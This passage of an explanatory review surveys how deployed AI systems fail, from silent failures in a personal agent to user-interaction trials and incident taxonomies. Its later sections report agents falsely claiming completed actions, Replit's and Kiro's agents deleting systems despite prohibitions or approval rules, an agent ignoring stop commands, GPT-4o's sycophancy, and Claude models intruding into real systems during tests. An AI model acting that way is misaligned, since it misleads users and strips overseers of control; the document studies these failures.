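recorded ratio = true ratio × (chance of recording a tool failure / chance of recording a planning failure)

The entire gap could arise even if tool failures and planning failures were equally common. This would happen if a tool failure were 3.4 times as likely to be noticed, 3.4 times as likely to be reported once noticed, and 3.4 times as likely to have enough detail for the study (3.4 × 3.4 × 3.4 ≈ 39). Nobody knows the real factors. Tool failures may well be more common than planning failures, but the GitHub figures can't show by how much.

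Even a complete list of failures wouldn't show how often an agent fails, because calculating that also requires the total number of times people used it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure reports | 40 | 80 |
| Total uses | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 uses | 4 | 0.8 |
| Share of failures that users report | 50% | 5% |
| Actual failures | 80 | 1,600 |
| Actual failure rate | 0.8% | 1.6% |

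GitHub reports alone can't show which of two agents fails more often, because they include neither the number of uses nor the share of failures that people report. Suppose agent B has twice as many reports as agent A but is used ten times as much. B then has one-fifth as many reports per use, which makes it look more reliable. But if A's users report half of its failures and B's users report only one in 20, perhaps because B's mistakes are harder to spot, B actually fails twice as often per use. Similarly, if reports about an agent double in a year, it may have become less reliable, or it may have twice as many users.

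In controlled tests, researchers know how many runs there were, so they can calculate a failure rate. Cemri and colleagues found failure rates from 41 to 86.7 percent across seven systems. These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because they were tested on different benchmarks. Researchers also chose the tasks, and a system's failure rate at writing chess programs is a poor guide to how often it would mishandle a refund.

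A company that runs an agent can measure its own failure rate. The shop in the refund example knew that 0.8 percent of requests had ended in a false confirmation, because the researcher had compared every confirmation with the payment records. When checking every run would take too long, a company can check a random sample of all runs, including those that appear successful.

A single well-documented report proves that a failure can happen. Counts of reports are more reliable for comparing failures that look alike to the person reporting them. For example, a failed tool call can look the same at first whether the agent or the outside service is to blame, so reporting bias probably distorts the split between those two causes less than it distorts the comparison between tool failures and planning failures. An outage may still skew the split somewhat, because it can affect many developers at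 once, and each of them may file a report.

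## What does following one live system for weeks reveal?

GitHub reports rarely show how long a failure lasted before anyone noticed. Wu studied the personal-assistant agent that produced the platform-crisis digest, looking for failures that had stayed hidden for a while.

The agent has run continuously on one Mac since early March 2026. It connects language models from eight providers to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, and sends messages over WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs gather material such as research papers, maintain a store of more than 1,100 notes and write daily summaries.

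The study covers the 22 incidents that reached the live system between 9 April and 2 June, continued for some time while every automatic indicator stayed green, and ended in a full postmortem. Each postmortem had to come before any fix and set out the chain of causes, a timeline, and why the failure happened then and not earlier. Wu adopted this procedure after the second incident and reconstructed the first two. Anthropic's Claude helped build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper.

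### Five classes of silent failure

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | The code is sound, but the computer or app it runs on behaves unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 lesser events |
| Wrong design assumption | The code relies on a file location, input format or other condition that doesn't hold in deployment | 4 |
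| Swallowed or diluted error | A component discards an error, or passes it on without its cause | 5 |
| Fabrication | The system turns faulty material into a confident false statement | 4 |
| Omission or blind spot | Someone skips a step in deployment, or a diagnostic tool fails and its empty output looks normal | 8 |

One environment quirk arose because developers worked on Linux while the live system ran on macOS. The Mac's version of a common text tool stops when it reads a malformed character, and this shut down the script that monitored other jobs. The script stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it.

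In one case of wrong design assumptions, a component looked for a registry file in three places, but the live system kept the file in a fourth. The component ran without its usual filter for five days. Its unit tests passed because they put the file where the component expected it.

In one case of a diluted error, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The backup model provider's free quota had run out, and its response gave that reason, but three programs in turn shortened the error until it no longer included the reason. An alert did reach a person, so "silent" is a loose description. Wu includes such cases because the alert contained nothing anyone could act on, and accepts that others might classify two or three incidents differently.

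The largest class includes a daily analysis job that developers wrote, tested and registered, but never added to the Mac's schedule. Since the job never ran, it logged no failure. A blog post by Wu (2026) reports that the user noticed after 48 hours, when two analyses were missing.

### From a malformed character to an industry analysis

The platform-crisis digest belongs to the fabrication class. It came from a nightly job that looks for themes in about 290 notes. A language model first extracts "signals" from the notes, and a model then combines them into an analysis.

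1. Text collected from the web contained a stray Unicode surrogate, which is half of a two-part code for a character and is invalid alone.
2. The surrogate caused an error while the job was writing a request to the model, so the request was cut short.
3. The adapter, a program that passes requests to the models, rejected the incomplete request with a "400" error.
4. The job's logging function wrote the error to standard output, the channel that the calling script read as data. Diagnostic messages should go to a separate channel, called standard error.
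5. The script saved lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" in its cache as if they were signals.
6. The model in the second step, which had instructions to find themes across different fields, wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face.
7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

In dependability engineering terms, the logging mistake was a dormant fault, the polluted cache was an error, and the failure occurred when the user received the digest. Wu added several defences afterwards, but considers a three-character change the most important. It sent the log messages to standard error, where the script could no longer read them as data.

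The other fabrications also began with misplaced or unlabelled material. In one, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the Mac's security settings.

Controlled tests can reproduce something similar. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that after a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure; when it did, agents reported the failure honestly. This supports Wu's view that the main remedy is to change what the system feeds the model. It also suggests that developers could have caught this kind of fabrication before release if they had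 tested what happens when the model receives an error message instead of data.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Each postmortem divides the cause of an incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts the incident, such as the malformed character. The amplifier is the design weakness that lets the problem spread, here the mixing of log messages with data. The concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing the problem. For the digest, that would include the model's fluent prose and the lack of any check that the cache held real signals.

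Wu argues that fixing only the trigger of a failure is cosmetic. Removing one bad character doesn't help much because others will come in from the web, but a system has a limited number of parts that amplify or conceal a failure, and its developers control them. For example, developers added a missing line of code to one script, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. A safeguard then skipped the new code in all eight without raising an alarm.

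This is good practical advice, but it's less impressive as a discovery. Wu reports that nearly every incident had all three parts, but the procedure required the writers to name all three. The study also included only failures that had stayed hidden, so something must have concealed each one.

### Failures that the monitor cannot see

The idea of a failure hidden from a system's own monitoring comes from research on cloud computing. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one program, user or operator observes that a system is unhealthy while the part of the system that checks for failures observes that it is healthy.

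| | Observer sees a healthy system | Observer sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Application sees a healthy system** | No failure | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| **Application sees a problem** | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, which the system can start to repair |

In one case at Azure, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network problems because of faults such as a driver bug. The monitoring system relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is running. The heartbeats travelled over a local connection through the host computer rather than over the faulty network, so the system did not detect the problem, and no repair began until a customer complained.

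Wu presents fabrication as a worse form of gray failure and calls it "fail-plausible". But a convincing fabrication doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' 2017 definition. If the user believes the digest, the system seems healthy to the user and the monitoring detects no problem, so under that definition there would be no failure. The incident becomes a gray failure only when the user grows suspicious.

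Huang and colleagues recommend that observers more closely track the conditions that affect the application, for instance by measuring the network delays customers would experience. That works when customers can tell that something is wrong, but detecting a fabricated digest requires comparing it with an independent source, just as the researcher in the refund example had to check the agent's confirmations against payment records.

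*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers some evidence that independent checks help. Advani searched 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations for cases in which an agent falsely claimed to have completed an action. Such claims appeared in nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations, but in only 3 percent of the failed telecom ones, where a simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani says more environments of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

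Asking another language model to read the transcript was much less effective. None of the model judges Advani tried on these conversations scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to rate a conversation as successful if its closing message was confident. Wu had a similar experience with a daily job in which a model reviewed the previous day's output. It found real problems, including one fabrication, but it also had a wrong file path and reported that a complete message was truncated.

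### How long the failures lasted, and who noticed them

Wu reports silences ranging from 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour silence began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw reserves that name, and if the file has any content, it instructs the model to reply with a bare acknowledgement when nothing needs attention. Another component removes these acknowledgements from outgoing messages, so the user's messages got no visible reply.

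In the 60-day case, a backup to an external drive kept failing with a permission error. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before the Mac's security log showed that scheduled jobs lacked permission to use the drive. The same restriction had blocked several of the diagnostic tools, and the system had recorded their empty output as normal.

But that backup failure probably did not go unnoticed for the whole 60 days. Wu describes weeks of work on it and elsewhere calls it a 60-day investigation, so somebody knew the backup was failing well before the end. It may still have counted as silent because nobody had enough information to fix it.

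Wu estimates, without a count, that a person reading the output noticed about 70 percent of the failures, making comments such as "this digest looks shallow". For two of the other ways of discovering failures, Wu gives only the words "high" and "rising". Wu also acknowledges having an unusually attentive operator, who eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to review the system as a user would. Most customers would be less likely to notice a shallow summary and wouldn't know which analysis should have arrived yesterday.

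The finding is still useful because reading the output takes little effort and, on this system, uncovered problems that the automatic checks had missed. But another team can't use it to estimate what share of its own failures a reader would catch.

### What the selection of incidents builds in

Wu's study excluded failures that unit tests caught, so its figure for them was bound to be near zero. Judging the tests would require knowing how many faults they stopped during the same weeks. The 22 postmortems would be identical whether the tests stopped 198 faults and missed 10 percent (22 of 220) or stopped only two and missed 92 percent (22 of 24).

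The audit of the first 15 incidents has the same problem. It found that the governance checks, which test how the system is running, could not have fully prevented any of them, though they might have given partial warning of two. But incidents qualified only if the automatic indicators had stayed green, so a result near zero is unsurprising. A more informative finding is that guards added later would block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

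The totals of 4,286 tests and 827 checks can also mislead, because they describe the system on 11 June, after the last incident. Wu's blog posts report 610 tests on 7 April and 692 the next day, with only 36 governance checks. A scan at the time found 26 active jobs that no governance rule covered. So when the system failed to catch the earliest incidents, it had about a sixth of the tests and less than 5 percent of the checks in those totals.

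At one point, 67 of the checks always passed because they were running empty code. The program was looking for their instructions in the wrong field. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that the new check for it raised no alarm.

A different bias affects the data on how long failures stayed hidden. The study does not include failures that were still hidden when it ended, so some may stay hidden longer than any Wu recorded.

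### Are half of all AI incidents silent?

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers incidents from many organisations and reports that 53 percent were silent. Evaluation blindness means that a system is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. Bajaj applies the idea to model training as well as deployment.

The summary describes the dataset as 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of them are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns. The 53 percent figure properly excludes these and is based on 19 of the 36 public incidents. Five of the 19 are failures of evaluation itself, which the paper defines as silent. Without that category, the figure is 14 out of 31, or 45 percent.

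The labels also warrant caution. The paper opens with a lawyer who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and presents this as a failure that no measurement revealed, but the dataset labels the incident "delayed" rather than silent. Another example, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, is conventional software dating from 1999. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second coder agreed on all 20 that they both classified, but that check covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. Bajaj also cites a related paper by the second coder and discloses the connection.

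Bajaj's references also contain mistakes. Two of the four recent papers cited on silent failures are listed with the identification numbers of Wu's and Advani's studies, but with different authors and titles.

Even if every label were correct, 53 percent would not be the share of all AI failures that are silent, because the incidents came from sources such as court records, regulators and the press. All of them eventually became public, and most were serious. Bajaj also uses "silent" for problems that people discover weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Many of Wu's incidents would not meet that definition, including the one that lasted 13 hours. The 2017 study of conventional software also classed 53 percent of its field-intrinsic failures as silent, but it used a third definition, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't establish a general rate.

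### How close the study comes to action research

Wu calls the work a longitudinal case study, but it has much in common with action research. The operators diagnosed each failure, changed the system, watched what happened and revised their categories. Sometimes a fix exposed a mistaken diagnosis, as in the refund example. During the backup investigation, they fixed a real problem with file ownership. They only learned that it wasn't the cause because the backup kept failing.

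The closest thing to a before-and-after test involved instructions meant to discourage fabrication. After Wu added them, certain patterns in one job's output, such as long causal chains and claims that one thing necessarily followed from another, became 53 to 92 percent less common. This is encouraging, but it measures how the model wrote rather than how often it was wrong, and a model can still invent events without using these patterns.

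It isn't clear whether the fixes reduced silent failures across the system as a whole. Wu counted at least 28 silent failures within the 22 incidents and says they kept appearing in new forms at a roughly constant rate. Wu also reports that incidents became less frequent after a new policy of removing old mechanisms before adding new ones. Both statements could be true, since one incident can contain several silent failures, but the paper gives no counts by period.

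The study also lacks several safeguards of good action research. No separate host organisation agreed on what counted as a failure, and the paper doesn't report that the operators wrote down predictions before each fix. The people who built the system also judged the repairs. Claude's involvement adds a further risk, because the same AI helped create the system, explain its failures and write up the results. Wu observes that an AI collaborator can jump from a symptom to a plausible fix. In one case, the operators made five successive fixes to a problem that required copying a single file.

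No independent coder applied the categories, and some of the boundaries are unclear. An environment quirk stopped the monitoring script, but an omission kept it down, so the failure could belong to two classes. Wu describes fabrication as specific to systems that use language models. Yet in one of the four cases, the model had failed to respond and an ordinary script presented leftover headings as a weekly review, so two careful coders might well classify it differently.

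The last nine incidents all fit the five existing classes, but that is weak evidence that the list is complete. If one incident in ten belonged to a new class, the chance of seeing none in nine would still be 39 percent. The operators were also sorting incidents into classes they had designed themselves.

Other researchers can check much of this because Wu has published all 22 postmortems. Two people who had not seen the original labels could sort the postmortems using written definitions and measure their agreement. They would still rely on the operators' accounts of what went wrong, so a stronger test would apply the same classes to new incidents in a system that someone else runs.

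## Which failures arise between an AI system and the people who rely on it?

Some failures depend on how people use an AI system, and few people check one as closely as Wu's operator did. A customer asking for a refund might forget to mention the gift card, misread the agent's reply, or approve a payment without looking at the amount.

A controlled test usually leaves the user out or scripts what the user does. The evaluator writes a complete request, and the answer goes straight to a scoring rule. In deployment, people decide what to ask, which details to include, whether to believe the answer and what to do next. Adding more questions to a test that holds those decisions constant won't reveal failures that depend on them.

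### Chatbots as medical advisers

The Science News figures on medical chatbots come from a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, which tested the same models on their own and with people using them. The trial used ten everyday scenarios, such as chest pain during pregnancy, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* Participants had to judge what might be wrong and what to do, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use any aid, such as an internet search.

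*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a trial with 1,298 participants in which people using LLMs identified at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. When researchers gave the medical scenarios directly to the same models, the models did so in 94.9 percent of cases.

The 94.9 percent figure for identifying the illness gives too favourable an impression of the models, even when they work alone. According to heise, they chose the right course of action in only 56.3 percent of cases, and a patient may care more about whether to go to hospital than about the name of the illness.

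According to DHInsights, a trade publication, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. That is about 0.75 correct suggestions per conversation, so at least a quarter of the conversations contained none. Some of the loss therefore came before participants had any advice to weigh, partly because they left out information from the scenario. Further loss came afterwards, since participants named only 1.33 conditions on average and so must have forgotten or rejected some suggestions, including correct ones.

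All three models are now dated, and a newer one might ask better questions or explain its advice more clearly. But these models could already recognise most of the conditions from a full description, so better medical knowledge alone is unlikely to close the gap.

Doctors learn much of what they know about a case by taking the patient's history, a step that is skipped when a test begins with a complete written case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted.

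### Does the user always make things worse?

*ChatBench* (2025) compared chatbots' accuracy on benchmark questions with the accuracy of people using those chatbots. With GPT-4o, people did worse than the model alone on 57 percent of the questions and better on 15 percent. With Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, they did worse on 39 percent and better on 44 percent.

Only 34 percent of the interactions went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. When people answered a question first alone and then with the chatbot, they corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. So a chatbot can help people even if it helps them less than its benchmark score suggests.

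Symptom-assessment apps may suit laypeople better than language models. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a randomised trial in Berlin, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked people to decide how urgently someone needed care. People who used a language model were right 54.8 percent of the time beforehand and 54.2 percent afterwards. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with a symptom-assessment app that the researchers describe as high-performing. This may be because the app asks the questions, so users don't have to know which details matter.

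Trained users may also get more from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, versus 32.4 percent for those without. In one case, nobody in the control group chose correctly. But expertise doesn't prevent misplaced trust. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians received a model's advice on skin conditions without being told that some of its answers and citations were wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

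The design of the conversation matters too. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a minimally instructed chatbot to two versions of an agent that guided people through preparing for an appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 adults in Google's health app. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe. Participants who had guided conversations more often felt prepared, but they took the survey immediately afterward, so it can't show whether their appointments went better.

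Evaluators can reproduce part of the interaction by simulating the patient. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on 1,000 cases, presented both as written descriptions and as conversations in which the model had to ask for the details. In conversation, the best model reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4 percent of cases and the worst in 21.9 percent. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested models and resident physicians with the same simulated patient on 60 difficult cases. The physicians were right about 48 percent of the time and the models 27 percent, and the physicians needed fewer turns.

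These tests are much cheaper than a trial and can reveal that a model asks poor questions, but they can't show whether a frightened person would answer accurately or follow the advice. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers studying symptom checkers need to recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms and the care they use at home.

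Tests without users can still reveal failures. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies. The study used written cases and did not need to recruit patients.

### Failures that users don't complain about

A company watching real conversations usually doesn't know the right answer, as researchers in a trial do, so it may rely on complaints. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to find out how much this misses. After removing immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests, they drew a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without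 their names.

The researchers' AI annotator judged that 62,557 of the conversations had failed. In 79 percent of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The researchers call these invisible failures. Another 12 percent had visible failures, and 9 percent had both kinds. Invisible and mixed failures could fit one or more of eight types.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops replying, with the goal unmet and no complaint |
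| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a different question |
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The AI keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without admitting it |
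| Partial recovery | Someone corrects a problem, but part of the goal remains unmet |
| Mystery failure | The goal remains unmet for no identifiable reason |

The walkaway was the most common type and is the hardest to recognise, since a user who leaves without a word may be satisfied or may have noticed the mistake and given up. "Invisible" therefore means that an observer can't see the failure in the conversation, though the user may have noticed it.

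Without complaints to work from, the researchers had to infer failures from the conversations. Three language models first checked each conversation for 50 signals from the AI, such as a factual error, and 13 from the user, such as repeating a request. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of these signals, without the conversation, to decide whether there had been a failure and, if so, what kind.

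Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 10,000 conversations for failure. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84 when they used the summaries and 0.62 when they read the conversations themselves. Potts and Sudhof chose the summaries because agreement was higher, but two judges who read the same summary are bound to agree more, even if the summary is wrong. Agreement on the signals was weaker, at 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for missing what the user wanted. All these figures measure agreement between AI models, and nobody could ask the original users whether they had got what they needed.

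The 79 percent figure also depends heavily on conversation length. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible, which is a better estimate of how often people who could have objected didn't. Even that rate would be a serious problem for a company that monitors only complaints.

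People probably object more often when they can check the answer. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can see that a program doesn't work.

### What changed with newer models

ChatGPT's answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. To see whether their results held for newer models, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations and replaced the original answers with ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the new conversations the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent for the newer models.

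Sonnet 4.6 never drifted off topic, whereas the old answers did in 3.7 percent of cases. It went ahead without asking for needed clarification in 21.7 percent of cases, down from 39.5 percent. But it gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9 percent of cases, up from 17.2 percent.

Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, and the common types were still the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Potts and Sudhof take this as evidence that the pattern will last. But a user who sends one message can't react to the answer, so nearly any failure in this test would count as invisible. The test can't show whether people have become better at noticing mistakes, or whether newer models make mistakes that are harder to notice.

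The fall in failures is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Potts and Sudhof say their annotator could reliably detect failures because it was far more capable than the models in WildChat. It had no such advantage over the newer models, and it judged some of its own answers. The 41.7 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the main study, where 63 percent of all conversations failed. If single-message conversations had failed at a rate of 41.7 percent in that study, almost every longer conversation would have had to fail.

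### Twelve ways an interaction breaks down

An AI agent acting on someone's behalf may do damage before that person reads anything, whereas a chatbot's user can ignore a bad answer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of these agent failures, built from two public incident repositories, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. Both collect publicly reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy, with a summary and links to press coverage. Neither is close to complete. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both.

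The repositories held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for incidents tagged as "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked each of the 950 remaining candidates against its press reports. They excluded 135 that didn't involve a deployed agent, 52 with no failure, and 68 in which the failure didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695. Two researchers independently screened 50 candidates, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85.

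A check of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over found 23 that belonged in the study. This suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents, a quarter of all that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failure modes.

Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly, so their incidents include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. This range let them compare systems that do little between a person's decisions with systems that do a lot. They rate autonomy as low if the person takes part in each step, and high if the agent takes the lead while the person delegates, approves or observes. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (kappa = 0.95). For the 12 modes, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

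| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| *During the interaction* | | |
| Unclear role: people don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance: they can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility: they can't see what the agent is doing or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control: they can't easily pause, redirect or restrict it | 45 | 36 |
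| Boundary violation: it does or reaches more than they thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| *When something goes wrong* | | |
| Failure goes undetected until it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop it or bring in a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
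| No effective repair: nobody can undo or put right the result | 22 | 20 |
| *Over time* | | |
| Behavioural drift: the agent moves away from its role or the user's current wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency: people rely on it for support, judgement or supervision | 49 | 5 |

An incident can have several modes, so the numbers add up to more than 695. They reflect press coverage rather than how often each failure happens.

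Failures during an interaction often arise because what people think they have permitted differs from what the agent can do. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31 and charged his card. The misunderstanding led to a purchase because Operator could place orders as well as report what it found.

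In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database after the founder had repeatedly told it not to make any changes. The founder found out only afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt has the same standing as any other instruction, so the agent may weigh it against the rest of the task. A database account without delete permission would have blocked the deletion.

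Noticing a problem doesn't help much if the user can't stop it. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw begin to delete her Gmail inbox. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails.

Problems that build up over time are harder to reproduce in a short test. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited the elevated access of the engineer who had asked it to fix a bug, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to the live system. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

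Experiments can capture some longer-term effects if they include people. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people worked through 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available to help, then did three more without it. A control group of 318 never had AI help. The people who had used the assistant did worse alone and gave up more readily. This dependency is much milder than most of those in the repositories, but a test of the model's ability at fractions would have missed it.

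### The same failure at low and high autonomy

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but often in different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure typically results in a bad document. Deloitte gave the Australian government a A$440,000 report with invented references, and an outside academic found them after publication. At high autonomy, the mistake can pass into other systems. A Lovable agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

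Failures also differ in how fully they can be repaired. Microsoft removed Copilot's false claim that a journalist had committed crimes he had only reported on. The claim came back after three days, but it could in principle be corrected. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The deletion bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

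Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than preventing it. This is too strong if it means that the level of autonomy matters little, because a wrong list of eggs is much less serious than an unwanted purchase. Some failure modes are also rare at one level of autonomy. Only six low-autonomy incidents involved a lack of timely intervention, and only five high-autonomy incidents involved dependency.

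The paper acknowledges that the result depends partly on how the taxonomy was built. About 65 percent of the incidents had low autonomy, so a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of autonomy from changes in the products and in what journalists chose to report. The two autonomy levels are also crude, because an incident counts as high autonomy whether the user approved the plan in advance or saw only a summary afterwards, even though the user could have stopped the plan only in the first case.

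### What benchmarks and incident records leave out

Wang and colleagues object that benchmarks for agent safety fix the user's role and score whether the model behaved safely. Such tests don't vary what the user knows about the agent's permissions, when the user could stop it, or whether anyone could undo the result. All three depend on how a company has set up the agent for its users. A model that does well on a benchmark could therefore be safe in one product but not in another.

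Evaluators could keep the model and the task the same while changing the configuration, then check whether a user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. For example, they could give Operator the egg request with permission to buy, to buy only after approval, and only to search. The version with approval would need real people, because a simulated user who always reads the approval request carefully would make the safeguard look better than it is.

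This experiment would also test the paper's main claim, that what people can do about a failure depends critically on the configuration, not only on the model. The incidents make that plausible, but they involve different products, models, tasks and users, so they can't show how much the configuration contributed.

The repositories can't settle it either, because neither has a field for the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions it took after the last human input, whether someone had to give approval at any point, whether the result was reversible, or who bore the harm. Wang and colleagues had to work out the autonomy level of every incident from press reports, which covered approval requirements and similar details too inconsistently to be coded.

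## Do safety tests predict how models misbehave in use?

Failures of conduct, such as flattery, dishonesty and reckless pursuit of a task, have little to do with whether a system is good at its job. A refund agent that misreads a pending payment as completed has failed in competence, but one that correctly identifies that the refund didn't go through and still reports success has failed in conduct.

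It's harder to test how an agent will behave than what it can do. An agent that solves a difficult problem in a test has shown that it can solve it, but an agent that tells the truth in a test may still be dishonest with users.

### A flattering model that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too geared towards pleasing people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

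Before release, OpenAI's update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run prepared prompts through a model. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for a while and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. It had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it released the update.

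Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI saw from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, which probably made it a poor check, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings.

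The case is weak evidence that tests can't predict how models behave in use, because OpenAI hadn't tested for sycophancy. Its published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so Gazzola and colleagues would probably have classed this as bad testing. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations, and says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

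### Attacks on real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

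These incidents fall between a controlled test and deployment. The evaluators chose the task but lost control of the environment, so the models' actions affected real systems. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where people aren't asking for a cyberattack. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, though the great majority of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

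Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. After a longer investigation, it decided it had trusted those statements too much. It now classes the behaviour as two forms of misalignment (a model not acting as its developers intend). One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

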